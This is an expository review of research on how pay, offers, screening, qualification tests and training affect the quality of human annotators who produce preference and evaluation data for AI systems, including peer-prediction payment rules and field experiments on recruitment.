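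Those designs treat all items as interchangeable, but comparisons aren't, because if A beats B and B beats C, then A probably beats C. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) uses this in a payment rule based on three people's reports, each comparing a different pair from the same three answers. Suppose Ana compares A with B, Ben compares C with B, and Cleo compares C with A. If Ana prefers A, then A is probably strong and B weak, so C is more likely to beat B than to beat A. Ana therefore earns a bonus if she and Ben both choose the first answer in their pairs or both choose the second, and pays a penalty if she and Cleo match in the same way. Honest reporting is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium in which everyone follows the same strategy pays more. The model leaves out the effort of judging carefully, so the result doesn't show that the rule encourages careful judgments.

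### What researchers have tested

All the results so far on equilibria and rates are proved, given the assumptions. There is far less evidence on how much these schemes would improve real annotation.

*How Humans Help LLMs* uses real preference datasets with simulated annotators who follow the paper's behavioral model. Self-consistency checks generally left the company better off than expert checks, especially on ambiguous data. The main simulation set δ to 0.02, so a careful annotator reversed only 1 percent of their choices, but the pattern held for other values too. Chen and colleagues calculated what 249 people who had ranked ten kinds of sushi would have earned under their rule. Over 75 percent would have earned a positive amount with their real rankings, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. Up to a quarter of presumably honest people would therefore have earned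 nothing or owed money, even after averaging 100 payments for each person. These people weren't working for the bonus, so they had no reason to misreport.

Liu, Cai and colleagues paid 90 annotators on Prolific to judge which of two answers was safer, for nine pairs each. Two of the pairs were gold questions, and annotators who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. A random half of the annotators saw gold questions with an added instruction to pick a particular response, and the other half saw ordinary gold questions. In the group with ordinary gold questions, annotators who got both right scored 92.2 percent on the other seven pairs, and those who missed at least one scored 81.1 percent. In the group with instructions, the figures were 90.3 and 83.3 percent.

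The experiment compares people who passed with people who failed, so it is evidence about how well gold questions identify good annotators. That evidence is weak, because gaps of 11 and 7 points in groups of 45 people could differ by chance. The paper interprets the larger gap as a sign that ordinary gold questions influence behaviour more strongly, but the experiment can't show that because everyone could earn the bonus. The seven other pairs had fairly clear answers, so the trial also provides little evidence about contested preferences.

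Experiments on peer prediction have had mixed results. Gao, Mao and colleagues ran the first controlled online experiment (*Trick or Treat*), a repeated game in which participants could coordinate on uninformative answers. Shnayder and colleagues consider it compelling evidence that multiple equilibria matter in practice, but they cite another study in which uninformative equilibria caused no apparent trouble. That study offered many possible answers, which makes coordination harder, whereas a rater comparing two AI answers has only two options. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) reports an experiment in which participants told the truth more often for fixed pay than for peer-prediction payments. However, the task took little effort, and nobody had told participants that honesty could be an equilibrium. An organiser trying peer prediction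 should probably explain that honest answers pay well, not just publish the payment formula.

### Who the models assume is in the pool

All of these models are about incentive effects. They take the annotator as given and predict how that person will respond to a payment rule. The participation constraint ensures only that the annotator accepts. Suppose a contract for judging medical advice is worth $15 an hour after accounting for the effort. A nurse who could earn $40 elsewhere will decline, and a student whose best alternative pays $12 will accept. The models then predict how careful the student will be, but they leave out whether the student can recognise bad medical advice.

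In the careful-or-coin-flip model, all fully careful annotators are equally good. A company that used it to compare two pools would interpret any difference in quality as a difference in effort. A student who reads every word but has to guess would look the same as a lazy nurse. Dasgupta and Ghosh allow people to differ in the accuracy they can reach with full effort, but they require everyone to do at least as well as a coin flip and suggest testing workers beforehand.

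*Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that most of this theory also assumes contracted professionals. Its own method is for ordinary, unpaid users. It shows them answers from two models, one known to be better, and gives more weight to the judgments of users who tend to prefer the better model's answers. This weighting changes the composition of the data without changing anyone's incentives.

#### Letting annotators choose their contract

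A company could learn about workers' ability by offering a menu of contracts. On the test with 20 gold questions and a pass mark of 16, an expert who takes care gets 90 percent right and passes 96 percent of the time, while a novice who takes care gets 70 percent right and passes 24 percent of the time. Care again costs $30, and both can choose either a flat $40 or $20 plus a $60 bonus for passing.

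The expert expects to gain about $47 from the bonus contract after the cost of taking care, compared with $40 from flat pay without taking any. The novice expects about $4 from the bonus contract with care and $20 without it, so the novice is better off with the $40 flat pay. The expert therefore chooses the bonus contract and the novice chooses flat pay, which lets the company tell them apart. The bonus also makes the expert work carefully. But the company pays the novice $40 for careless labels. It would do better to offer flat pay for a different job, such as writing questions for the AI system, where it can check the quality of the work.

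Like other performance-based pay, the menu sorts people correctly only if they can judge their own chances of passing. Anyone who thinks they have less than an 83 percent chance will take the flat $40, and cautious experts will need even better odds to turn it down. The two 2025 papers consider only a single contract for each annotator, so they neither prove nor test anything about menus.

### How rewarding agreement affects minority views

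Suppose 80 percent of annotators prefer concise answers, 20 percent prefer detailed ones, and all of them are careful and consistent. The company pays 10 cents each time an annotator matches a randomly chosen colleague. Over 100 comparisons, an honest member of the majority earns $8 and an honest member of the minority earns $2. The minority member could also earn $8 by pretending to prefer concise answers.

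Subtracting chance agreement doesn't help. If the concise answer comes first half the time, the majority member would average +0.3 points per item under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, and the minority member −0.3. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their proof requires annotators to be similar, which they consider reasonable for judging the quality of AI answers but doubtful for political opinions. For their main test they chose a fairly uniform group, women aged 30 to 49 who had mostly grown up in the same parts of Japan, but the rule also held up in tests on more varied groups.

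Some people in the minority will misreport their preferences (an incentive effect), others will leave (a retention effect) and, if the terms are public, still others will never apply (a recruitment effect). All three effects push the data towards unanimous support for concise answers. Measured agreement rises, so the company may conclude that quality has improved.

Removing people who often disagree has the same result. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists this among the decisions developers must make, and notes that they often give only partial reasons for such choices or none at all. Whether to remove these people depends on the annotators' job. Frequent disagreement suggests mistakes if they are meant to apply the company's written rules, but it is part of what the company is paying for if they are meant to represent the people who will use the system.

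Self-consistency checks treat both groups alike, since someone who always prefers detailed answers is as consistent as someone who always prefers concise ones. Gold questions can also be fair to both if they test for things like invented facts and avoid matters of taste. A company that wants careful work without losing minority views could pay the bonus for passing both kinds of check, regardless of agreement with colleagues. The gold questions would catch people who follow a simple rule, such as picking the longer answer, if the longer answer is wrong in about half of them.

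## Experiments that change the offer people see before they join

Payment models treat the group of annotators as fixed, but the advertised terms also affect who joins. Several experiments have varied those terms and examined who responded. In most of them, participants then worked for the reward they had been offered, so any difference in their work combines recruitment and incentive effects. A developer choosing between two complete offers needs to know this combined effect.

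### Cash, lotteries and charity

*You Get Who You Pay for* (Hsieh and Kocielnik, 2016) reports two experiments with US workers on Mechanical Turk. In both, the researchers paid workers $1 for a survey about their values, then invited them to do an optional brainstorming task. The two values that mattered were openness to change (a liking for independence and novelty) and self-transcendence (concern for other people's welfare).

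In the first experiment, workers had to list five to ten unusual uses for a 25-cent coin. A random half chose between 25 cents and a one-in-a-hundred chance of $25. The rest chose between 25 cents and a 25-cent donation to charity. In total, 165 people completed the task.

Of the 83 people offered a choice between cash and a lottery ticket, 30 chose the ticket. They were more open to change and more willing to take risks than those who took the cash. They also gave an average of 1.5 ideas beyond the required five, compared with 0.7 for those who took the cash, and reviewers rated their ideas as slightly more original. The other 82 people could choose between cash and a donation, and 27 chose the donation. These 27 cared more about other people's welfare than those who took the cash, but produced about as many ideas.

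The lottery ticket itself may have put people in a more inventive mood. Hsieh and Kocielnik argue that at least part of the difference came from who chose the lottery, because people's values predicted how many ideas they gave. But if the lottery had attracted productive people through their values, the same value should have predicted both who chose it and who gave extra ideas. Instead, a liking for novelty predicted the choice, and a liking for independence predicted the extra ideas.

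Nearly everyone in this experiment had also agreed to take part before seeing the rewards, so the experiment shows which reward people prefer but hardly tests whether a reward changes who joins.

The second experiment did test this. Hsieh and Kocielnik randomly gave each of 817 workers one of seven offers for listing uses for a brick, and 392 completed the task. Cash attracted the most people, followed by the lottery. The donation attracted fewer than no reward at all. This table shows the number of extra ideas from each group of recruits, as a multiple of the number from unpaid recruits:

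| Reward | Lower value | Higher value |
|---|---|---|
| Cash (5 or 25 cents) | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Lottery (1 in 100 chance of $5 or $25) | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| Donation (5 or 25 cents) | 0.98 | 0.50 |

Only the figures for 25 cents in cash (0.63) and the 25-cent donation (0.50) differed significantly from the unpaid group's. The unpaid recruits did more work than the people who came for 25 cents. The $25 lottery may have had no effect (p = 0.18), and the smaller rewards made no clear difference. The originality of the ideas did not differ between the offers, so the first experiment's gain in originality did not recur.

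Openness to change predicted about equally well who would accept the lottery and who would work without pay. Hsieh and Kocielnik suggest that open people like brainstorming. Cash may have also attracted people who liked the task less.

#### Why the result mixes two effects

The experiment does not separate recruitment from incentives, because people worked under the reward that had attracted them. Someone who gets 25 cents for five ideas may feel that the job is done after the fifth, but might have carried on for fun without pay. The figure of 0.63 could therefore come from less interested recruits, from a payment that made interested people stop early, or from both.

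Adjusting for people's values only partly separates the two effects. More open people gave more ideas, so the kind of person who joins matters. But the survey measured how much people liked independence with only two questions, and the answers to them did not agree closely. People may also have differed in ways the survey did not measure, such as how much spare time they had.

A second random draw after people had joined, like the one Leaver and colleagues used with Rwandan teachers, would have given a much clearer answer. Suppose a random half of the unpaid recruits had learned, just before starting, that they would get 25 cents after all. They would then have had the same pay as the cash recruits and differed only in how they were recruited. If the other unpaid recruits produced 100 extra ideas and the same number of cash recruits produced 63, there would be three main possibilities:

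- If the surprised volunteers also produced 100, the whole gap of 37 would be a recruitment effect.
- If they produced 63, the whole gap would be an incentive effect.
- If they produced 80, recruitment would account for 17 and incentives for 20.

This would still divide the gap in only one order, since the researchers could hardly make the cash recruits work for nothing.

If the gap is a recruitment effect, a developer could recruit volunteers and pay them afterwards without losing effort. If it is an incentive effect, paying them would remove the advantage of recruiting volunteers.

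Hsieh and Kocielnik also warn that any single reward will attract people who are alike in some way, which is a problem if the pool is supposed to cover a range of views. They suggest letting people choose between rewards or tailoring the reward to each person. A developer could not do this on Prolific, which does not allow lotteries or vouchers.

### Larger prizes and better translators

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Crowdsourcing with All-Pay Auctions*, could better separate the two effects because many people in their experiment worked for more than one reward. They used Taskcn, a Chinese website where clients post tasks with a prize. Anyone can submit a solution, but usually only the winner gets paid. In June 2009 they posted 120 translation tasks and 28 programming tasks, each with a randomly assigned prize of 100 or 300 yuan (about $15 or $44).

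The larger prize attracted about ten more translations per task. Most submissions were machine translations or copies of earlier entries, but about three of the extra ten were genuine. Raters who did not know the study's purpose judged the genuine translations on a seven-point scale, and those for the larger prize scored 0.33 points higher. The larger prize also drew more entries to the programming tasks, but the improvement in quality was too small to distinguish from chance.

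Liu, Yang and colleagues compared each translator's work across tasks to find out whether people had tried harder for 300 yuan. The effect of the larger prize then fell from 0.33 to −0.03, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.29 to 0.23. The same people did no better for three times the money, so the improvement seems to have come from better translators entering.

This is some of the clearest evidence that an offer can improve quality through recruitment alone, but the comparison depends on only 43 percent of the people who submitted a genuine translation, those who entered more than one task. They also chose which tasks to enter. If they entered the lower-paying contests only when the text seemed easy, their work there would look better, which could hide an incentive effect.

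#### An early strong entry

Entrants on Taskcn can see earlier submissions unless the author has protected them. Liu, Yang and colleagues used this to test another part of the offer in 80 of the translation tasks, by posing as an ordinary user and posting an excellent translation early. Later genuine entries scored 0.62 points lower than entries to the other tasks, and they came from people whose work in the experiment was generally weaker. Apparently, good translators saw the early entry and stayed away, while people who pasted in machine translations entered anyway.

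The researchers emphasise this change in who entered. But the same person's translations were also 0.61 points worse when there was a strong early entry, almost as large a fall as in the overall comparison, so discouragement among those who entered may have mattered at least as much.

In a public contest to break an AI model's safeguards, a leaderboard that shows an impressive early attack could similarly put off the most capable entrants. Liu, Yang and colleagues suggest hiding both the submissions and the entrants' level of experience.

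### Changing the description of the work

An organiser can also change the offer without changing the pay. Lyons and Zhang (2019), in *Trade-offs in motivating volunteer effort*, did this on Zooniverse, a website where unpaid volunteers help scientists classify images. In a task close to AI annotation, volunteers answered six questions about each photograph of grazing land in Kenya, such as whether it showed trees, shrubs or animals.

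Zooniverse emailed 3,300 randomly chosen members, split into three equal groups. The basic invitation only described the project. A second version added that contributions would advance crowd science and machine learning, and a third added that they would save the researchers time and replace paid student assistants. Each group had its own project page, with a matching extra sentence on the front page and in the project description.

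Between 61 and 72 people took part from each group. Volunteers who received the basic invitation answered all six questions correctly for 35 percent of their images. Those who read the message about advancing science did so for 49 percent (p = 0.03), and those who read the message about saving labour did so for 45 percent, although the latter's difference from the basic group could be chance (p = 0.155). Volunteers who read either message also classified fewer images. The basic group classified more than twice as many as the group that read about saving labour, but the total time people spent did not differ between groups.

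The value of this trade depends on what the organiser can check. If the basic group labels 100 images and gets 35 entirely right, while the more careful group labels 50 and gets 45 percent entirely right, the careful group supplies 22 or 23 correct images instead of 35, but only 27 or 28 with errors instead of 65. Having fewer errors matters for training data because the developer usually can't tell which labels are wrong.

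Lyons and Zhang say they can't separate a change in who took part from a change in how people worked. They suspect that the messages led to a better match between volunteers and the task. Between 39 and 48 percent of each group answered a survey, and their answers suggest that the messages attracted different people. Those who had read about saving labour spent less time on Zooniverse and were less likely to have worked in science than those who got the basic invitation. But they were at least as accurate, so if recruitment helped, it was probably not by bringing in experts.

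#### Pay, purpose and credit together

Literat (2017), in *Tapping into the Collective Creativity of the Crowd*, posted 42 versions of a task on Mechanical Turk, varying both the pay and the description. The task was to write the next sentence of a children's story about a snail called Hashtag or to draw a picture for it. Each version collected 100 submissions. The pay was 5, 10 or 20 cents, and some versions also mentioned a bonus for the best entry, a charitable or commercial purpose, or whether contributors would get credit as co-authors.

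Some terms that slowed recruitment improved the work. Collecting 100 submissions took 553 hours when the advertisement offered credit and 358 hours when it mentioned no bonus, purpose or credit, but Literat concludes that credit made the submissions more creative. A charitable purpose slowed recruitment slightly but raised novelty scores by 0.22 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Raising pay from 5 to 20 cents cut recruitment time from 491 hours to 241 and raised usefulness scores by 0.2 points.

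The experiment has the same flaw as Hsieh and Kocielnik's study because everyone worked under the advertised terms. Workers also found the tasks themselves and could search for the word "bonus", so the offers did not reach comparable groups of people. The charity results are still a useful contrast. Literat's contributors kept their pay and also helped a charity, whereas Hsieh and Kocielnik's donation replaced the pay and attracted fewer people than offering nothing.

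### Revealing the payment later

Fiore, Cheshire and colleagues (2014), in *Incentives to Participate in Online Research*, came closer to a two-stage design by varying the advertised and actual payments separately. They recruited users of an American dating website for a study of online relationships that lasted several weeks. People first saw an advertisement, and those who clicked on it learned the actual payment before deciding whether to join. Four experiments, each with different users, produced these results:

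| Advertised payment | Actual payment | Share of clickers who joined |
|---|---|---|
| None | $15 | 33.9% |
| $15 | $15 | 41.2% |
| None | $60 | 50.9% |
| $60 | $60 | 48.2% |
| $15 | $60 | 57.0% |
| $60 | $60 | 43.4% |
| Gift card, value not stated | $15 | 35.2% |
| Gift card, value not stated | $60 | 55.8% |

People who clicked on an appeal to help research and were then unexpectedly offered $15 were less likely to join than people who had expected the money. In a separate round of recruitment, 42.1 percent of those who clicked on the same appeal joined without payment. Fiore and colleagues interpret this as crowding out, in which payment weakens people's own reasons for doing something, for example by making an interesting task look like a bad deal. But the unpaid round was not part of the random assignment, so its users may have differed in other ways.

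An unexpected $60 did not discourage volunteers. For people who expected $15, a surprise increase to $60 worked better than advertising $60 from the start.

The numbers of questionnaires and questions people answered after joining did not differ significantly in any of the experiments, even between those who got $15 and those who got $60. The researchers did not measure the quality of the answers, so the results do not distinguish careful participants from careless ones.

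The timing of the surprise also limits what the study can show about incentives. About half of those who clicked left after seeing the payment, so those who stayed for $15 may have differed from those who stayed for $60, even though the same gift-card advertisement had attracted both groups.

### Job advertisements that offer more money

High pay may attract people who care about the money and not about the work. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, tested this when the Mexican government was hiring 350 community development agents for some of the country's poorest municipalities. The agents were to find out which public services people lacked and report this to the federal government. Of the 106 recruitment sites, 65, chosen at random, offered 5,000 pesos a month (about $500), and the other 41 offered 3,750.

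A three-hour screening exam drew 2,254 people. Those at the higher-wage sites had earned about 820 pesos more a month in their previous jobs, and they scored half a point higher on a 12-question intelligence test. They also scored slightly higher on a questionnaire about motivation for public service. Other measures of public spirit were mixed. Applicants at the higher-wage sites were about 10 percentage points less likely to have done charity work in the past year, but they gave away just as much in a hypothetical dictator game.

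Recruitment and incentive effects can also mix in the exam. Applicants had more reason to want the job if it paid more, so they may have tried harder on the test or given more flattering answers about their motivation. Dal Bó and colleagues looked for signs of this in their data and found none. Their result for previous earnings is also harder to explain this way, because effort on the exam could not change what applicants had already earned, although some may have exaggerated it.

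Higher pay also made selected applicants more likely to take the job. At the lower wage, 43 percent accepted, compared with about 58 percent at the higher wage. Much of the difference came from people the operators could no longer reach three or four weeks after the exam. Platforms that leave annotators waiting weeks for a first task may lose people in the same way, and testing applicants would not reveal this loss.

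#### When higher pay attracts more motivated people

Dal Bó and colleagues explain the result with a simple model. Ignoring the cost of applying, a person wants the job if

w + π > v

where w is the wage, π is the value the person places on doing public service and v is what the person could earn elsewhere. Better-qualified people have a higher v. Raising w therefore always attracts better-qualified applicants, but its effect on motivation depends on how π and v are related.

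If people's motivation is unrelated to what they could earn elsewhere, raising the wage can lower the average motivation of applicants. For example, two people could each earn 10 elsewhere, and one values public service at 4 and the other at 1. At a wage of 8, only the more motivated person applies, since 8 + 4 is more than 10 and 8 + 1 is less. At a wage of 10, both apply, and average motivation falls from 4 to 2.5.

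Now suppose more capable people also care more about public service. The less capable of two people could earn 8 elsewhere and has a motivation of 1, and the more capable could earn 12 and has a motivation of 3. At a wage of 8, only the less capable person applies. At 10, both apply, and average motivation rises from 1 to 2.

The Mexican results fit the second case. Annotation could fit either, depending on the subject. If the doctors who care most about accurate medical advice are also the ones hospitals pay best, a low rate will lose the people a developer wants. If skill and interest are unrelated, low pay works as a crude filter for interest but also drives away skilled annotators.

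### What the offer tells people about the job

Other recruitment experiments had different results. According to Leaver and colleagues' summary of a 2019 study by Deserranno in Uganda, the prospect of higher earnings discouraged public-spirited people from applying to be village promoters, and the recruits made less effort and were less likely to stay. In Zambia, Ashraf and co-workers (2020) found that emphasising career prospects drew some less public-spirited applicants for community health work. But the people hired were just as public-spirited and more talented overall, and health outcomes improved.

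The results may differ because an offer affects what applicants think the job is like, as well as attracting or deterring them through the reward itself. In Mexico, the advertisements described the same government post, and a higher salary did little to change how applicants saw the job. But high expected earnings for a village promoter may make the work seem more about making money than helping neighbours. In Zambia, the emphasis on careers may have made the job look like a serious profession with room to advance, which would appeal to ambitious people whether or not they were public-spirited. Selection among the applicants could then explain why the people hired were no less public-spirited.

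The Mexican data hint that people infer something about a job from the offer. The higher-wage sites attracted fewer people with below-average scores on the intelligence test, although higher pay alone gives nobody a reason to stay away. Dal Bó and colleagues suggest that weaker candidates took the high wage as a sign of tougher competition and did not bother to apply.

Their model allows a rival explanation, which is that motivation and earning power may be correlated in Mexico but not in Uganda. The experiments also measured different things, since the Mexican evidence on motivation comes from what applicants wrote in an exam and the Ugandan evidence comes from the commitment recruits showed on the job. Comparing these three studies cannot settle which explanation is right, because the countries, jobs and offers all differed.

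The pay and wording of an advertisement for AI feedback work signal who should apply. An employer could advertise the same task, comparing legal answers, as "data labelling" at $15 an hour or "expert evaluation" at $100. The second advertisement would probably attract more lawyers, but it might also deter a capable paralegal who assumes they wouldn't meet the standard. The Zooniverse experiment suggests that even a sentence about the work's purpose can change the quality of the labels, whether by attracting different people or by making the same people more careful.

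A developer could test the offer's wording and pay rate separately by randomising each across regions or mailing lists, then giving everyone who responds the same short trial for the same pay. This removes differences in the immediate reward, but people who expect $100 an hour afterwards still have more reason to do well in the trial than people who expect $15. To remove this difference, the developer would have to tell everyone before the trial that all successful applicants will get the higher rate.

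## Studies of screening, training and qualification tests

The offer determines who applies, and screening determines who gets in. Organisers of annotation work use five main kinds of screen:

- A track record. Mechanical Turk counts the tasks each worker has completed and the share that clients approved, and a client can set a minimum for both.
- A qualification test. Applicants answer sample questions, and the organiser admits those who reach a pass mark.
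- Agreement with the researchers. This is a test in which the right answers are the researchers' own judgments, sometimes on matters of taste.
- A credential, such as a degree or a licence.
- A trial period, in which people do a small amount of real work before the organiser offers them more.

Screening helps to the extent that good annotators pass more often than bad ones. Suppose a test has 18 yes-or-no questions and allows one mistake. Someone who is right 90 percent of the time has a 45 percent chance of passing, and someone who is right 80 percent of the time has a 10 percent chance. If both types apply in equal numbers, 82 percent of those admitted will be the better type, and the pool's average accuracy will rise from 85 to 88 percent. However, the test will turn away more than half of the better applicants. Screening cannot improve a pool much if its members are all about equally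 good, however strict the test.

### Track records and claimed expertise

Approval ratings are the easiest screen to apply because the platform already has them. The amount of experience required varies. *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (2021) cites three computer science papers that set the minimum at 1,000 approved tasks, whereas guides in other fields recommend 100, which is when Mechanical Turk's approval percentage takes effect.

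Kazai, Kamps and Milic-Frayling (2013), in *An Analysis of Human Factors and Label Accuracy in Crowdsourcing Relevance Judgments*, measured the effect of admitting only workers with a strong approval record. Mechanical Turk workers judged whether pages from scanned books were relevant to a search topic, such as the sinking of the Titanic. Trusted assessors had already judged the same 800 pages. The researchers posted the work on eight sets of terms, combining two levels of pay (10 or 25 cents), two amounts of work (5 or 10 pages) and two entry rules. Half of the tasks were open to anyone, and half required workers to have more than 100 approved tasks and an approval rate above 95 percent.

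The average worker was right 63 percent of the time on the restricted tasks and 52 percent on the open ones. Kazai and colleagues also filtered the labels after collecting them, rejecting work from people who spent under 20 seconds a page and mostly ignored an instruction to type in the page's last word. Accuracy rose from 48 to 60 percent on the open tasks, but only from 64 to 66 percent on the restricted ones. A simple filter therefore achieved much of the same gain in accuracy as the entry rule. But it also removed many correct labels, since only 78 percent of the labels it rejected from the open tasks were wrong, and only 47 percent of those from the restricted tasks.

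Some of the 11-point gap between workers may be an incentive effect rather than a recruitment effect, because workers with a good rating risk damaging it if their work is rejected. Among the workers whose tasks the filter rejected, those on the open tasks left 2,303 labels blank, while those on the restricted tasks left only 125 blank and clicked at random instead, which looks more like finished work. A client who promises to accept everything, as in the proofreading experiment by Ho and colleagues, removes this risk and may lose some of the quality that the rating seemed to guarantee.

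A high approval rating also doesn't guarantee that a worker will be careful. For *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) recruited 200 Mechanical Turk workers with approval ratings of at least 99 percent and more than 1,000 approved tasks. Of these, 31 percent failed an attention check, an item with a highlighted instruction to ignore the question and choose particular answers. If most clients approve nearly everything, a 99 percent rating mainly shows that a worker has done a lot of tasks.

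People who claim more knowledge of a topic can be less accurate on it. Kazai and colleagues asked workers how familiar they were with each topic and assured them that the answer would not affect their pay. On the open tasks, accuracy fell from 56 percent among those who claimed minimal knowledge to 33 percent among those who claimed extensive knowledge. On the restricted tasks, it hardly varied. The drop probably occurred because careless workers chose flattering answers, not because knowledge made workers less accurate. Applicants have even more reason to exaggerate when a claimed degree gets them into better-paid work. An organiser who can't check credentials can at least ask about them in an earlier survey, before anyone knows which answer qualifies them for the work.

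### Choosing people compared with paying them

Mitra, Hutto and Gilbert made the most direct comparison of screening, training and payment in *Comparing Person- and Process-centric Strategies for Obtaining Quality Data on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2015). According to a summary of the study from a Virginia Tech class, workers did four tasks that called for judgment:

- estimating the number of people in a picture, by choosing one of five ranges;
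- rating how positive or negative a tweet was, on a five-point scale;
- finding the word that did not belong in a list of five;
- rating the credibility of a tweet about a world event.

Screening was a reading comprehension test. In training, workers saw examples of good annotation and had to pass some practice items before they could start. The financial incentive doubled a worker's pay for an answer that matched the majority's. Some groups got more than one of these.

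Screening and training both improved the work, and the bonus had the least effect. Combining all three gave the best results, but adding the bonus to screening or training made no statistically significant difference. In the first three tasks, workers who got only the bonus did worse than workers without any help or bonus, and so did workers admitted under the usual rule of 95 percent approval and 100 tasks. Both differences may be due to chance, but they give no support to the bonus or the approval rule, the two methods that clients find easiest to use. Workers without any help or bonus were right 55 to 80 percent of the time on questions where guessing would score 20 percent, so there was some room for improvement.

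The study's results favour choosing and training people over paying them a bonus, but it tested only this particular bonus. Small tasks often pay a few cents, and doubling that may not make careful work worthwhile. The bonus also depended on other people's answers, which a careful worker can't control. Money did help in the proofreading experiment, where a bonus of twice the base payment rewarded finding errors. In the combined condition, people who had passed a reading test and been trained may already have been working about as well as they could, leaving less for a bonus to improve. That is an interaction between recruitment and incentives, like the one in the example of the volunteers and the crowd workers.

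Kazai and colleagues found that, after filtering, raising the payment from 10 to 25 cents increased the accuracy of the labels from 61 to 65 percent. The average worker's accuracy rose from 58 to 61 percent, which could be chance. Label accuracy improved more clearly than the average worker's accuracy because accurate workers did a larger share of the better-paid work. By comparison, the entry rule made a difference of 11 points to the average worker's accuracy.

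Nobody assigned these workers to a pay level, so the effect of pay combines recruitment and incentive effects. Only one worker in eight had any approved work at both pay levels, too few to show much about how the same person responds to higher pay.

### Training and feedback

Some organisers keep testing people after admission and tell them how they did. A visible gold question looks like ordinary work, but the annotator sees the correct answer after responding. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021) compared visible gold with other standard ways to improve quality. Workers drew a box around every face in photographs that contained between 1 and 14 faces. The score for each face was the overlap between the worker's box and the correct box, as a percentage of the total area the two covered, or zero if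 the worker missed the face.

All the workers came from a group of more than 8,000 who had already qualified for this kind of task, so the experiment tested what helps after screening. Pay averaged about 4 cents per face throughout.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary task, with one rate for up to 7 faces and another for 8 or more | 73.7 |
| Visible gold on every fifth image or so | 75.5 |
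| Splitting each image into small jobs | 67.5 or 71.7, depending on the version |
| Pay in exact proportion to the number of faces | 69.1 |
| 4 cents an image, plus a bonus for each further face marked correctly | 59.5 |
| Passing the image from worker to worker | 55.6 |

Only the visible gold condition did better than the ordinary task. The bonus did not, even though it paid for correct work and a careful worker could earn as much as before. Hettiachchi and colleagues think workers were unwilling to do a lot of extra work for money they might not get. But workers could also see the guaranteed 4 cents before accepting, so the offer may have put off the better ones. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because each group saw its own terms from the start.

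An improved version of visible gold reached 79.3. It tested people often at first and less often later, showed a running score, paid bonuses to those above certain thresholds, and blocked anyone who had a low average and failed three gold questions in a row.

That gain combines several effects. The correct answers train people in what the client wants, while the bonuses and the threat of a block are incentives. Blocking is also a late form of screening. Hettiachchi and colleagues noticed that many people in the visible gold groups left after a few images, and welcomed this as a sign that the checks were driving some workers away, which would be a retention effect. A developer who wants to know which part matters could show the correct answers to a random half of the annotators and enforce the consequences for a separately chosen random half. In the one such comparison the researchers made,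 it did not matter whether the consequence was a bonus (74.7) or a warning (75.5).

#### Feedback with repeated cuts

In *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned Mechanical Turk workers to four ways of writing multiple-choice questions about a passage of text. One group only wrote questions, and a second also explained the reasoning behind each question. The other two groups took a tutorial and then wrote questions in three rounds. After each round, workers received feedback and some were eliminated. Experts graded the work in one of these groups. In the other, experts graded only the tutorial and first round, and the best workers graded the later rounds.

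The top 60 percent of those who finished the tutorial went on to the first round, and the top 80 percent advanced from each round after that. Of 150 people who completed the tutorial, 20 percent qualified for the final round. The cuts alone would have left about 31 percent, so others presumably dropped out. People who completed the expert version spent six or seven hours in training and earned about $120 for it.

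Nangia and colleagues measured quality by how much better people did than AI models on the finished questions, counting only questions with an undisputed answer. When experts did the grading, people beat the weaker of two models by 13.9 percentage points, compared with 7.0 on questions from the group that only wrote them. For the stronger model, the gaps were 6.7 and 2.9. When workers did the grading, the gap was 9.7 for the weaker model but only 1.4 for the stronger one, so most of the advantage depended on expert grading. The experts also agreed with each other much more than the worker graders did.

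Despite the extra effort that went into the harder questions, models trained on them did not do noticeably better than models trained on the others, but each set had only about 1,500 questions. The models also date from 2021 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence of how hard the questions would be for current AI systems.

#### Why training is not selection

Training changes the annotators a developer already has, while selection changes who is in the pool and requires other people to choose from. The expert version in Nangia and colleagues' study combined the two, so its advantage can't be attributed to either one alone.

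Comparing scores before and after training does not fully solve the problem, because part of any high score is luck. Suppose 100 applicants average 60 on a first test. The organiser keeps the best 50, who averaged 70, and trains them, after which they average 80. Some of the 50 did well by chance, and without training they might have averaged only 66 on a second test. In that case selection added 6 points and training 14, not the 10 points each that you get by subtracting the averages. An organiser can separate the two effects by testing everyone twice and, between the tests, training only a random half of those who passed. The untrained half's second score estimates how the whole selected group would have done without training.

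### A good test score and careful routine work

Applicants may try much harder on a qualification test than in ordinary work, because a few minutes of work decide whether they get in. Suppose Dana is right 85 percent of the time regardless of the stakes, while Eli is right 90 percent of the time when a job depends on it and 70 percent otherwise. Eli scores higher on the test, so the developer selects Eli, who is the worse annotator after admission. In the notation of the two-stage design, the test measures quality under a reward w that disappears on admission.

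Hettiachchi and colleagues' data are consistent with this concern. In one version of the experiment, workers got all the visible gold questions at the beginning, much like a qualification test. Their accuracy then declined as they worked through more images, as it did among workers who saw no gold questions. When the gold questions continued, quality held steady. Fatigue may have contributed to the decline, but continued checks were enough to prevent it.

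Zhang and colleagues, who wanted to find workers who could evaluate summaries of articles, tried to allow for the problem by adding a trial. The 200 workers first learned six criteria from examples and then rated some summaries. Twenty-six passed, with at most one mistake. The researchers invited them to rate 40 more summaries in about an hour, at $7.50 for the whole job. Nineteen started, and the 12 who finished went on the list of approved workers.

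Everyone who finished the trial was approved, so it mainly selected people who would put up with an hour of repetitive work for that pay. One of the 12 passed the test with a single mistake but submitted most of the trial in less time than it takes to read the articles. Removing this person's ratings raised the group's agreement from 0.40 to 0.45 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A better trial would also have counted accuracy on hidden gold questions.

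The approved workers still had far higher agreement than others. On a new task, comparing pairs of summaries, the eight who completed it reached 0.53, while 276 workers who had met only the basic requirements reached 0.08. Practice probably explains some of the difference, because the approved workers had already rated dozens of summaries and each did all 30 items, while the others did about two items each.

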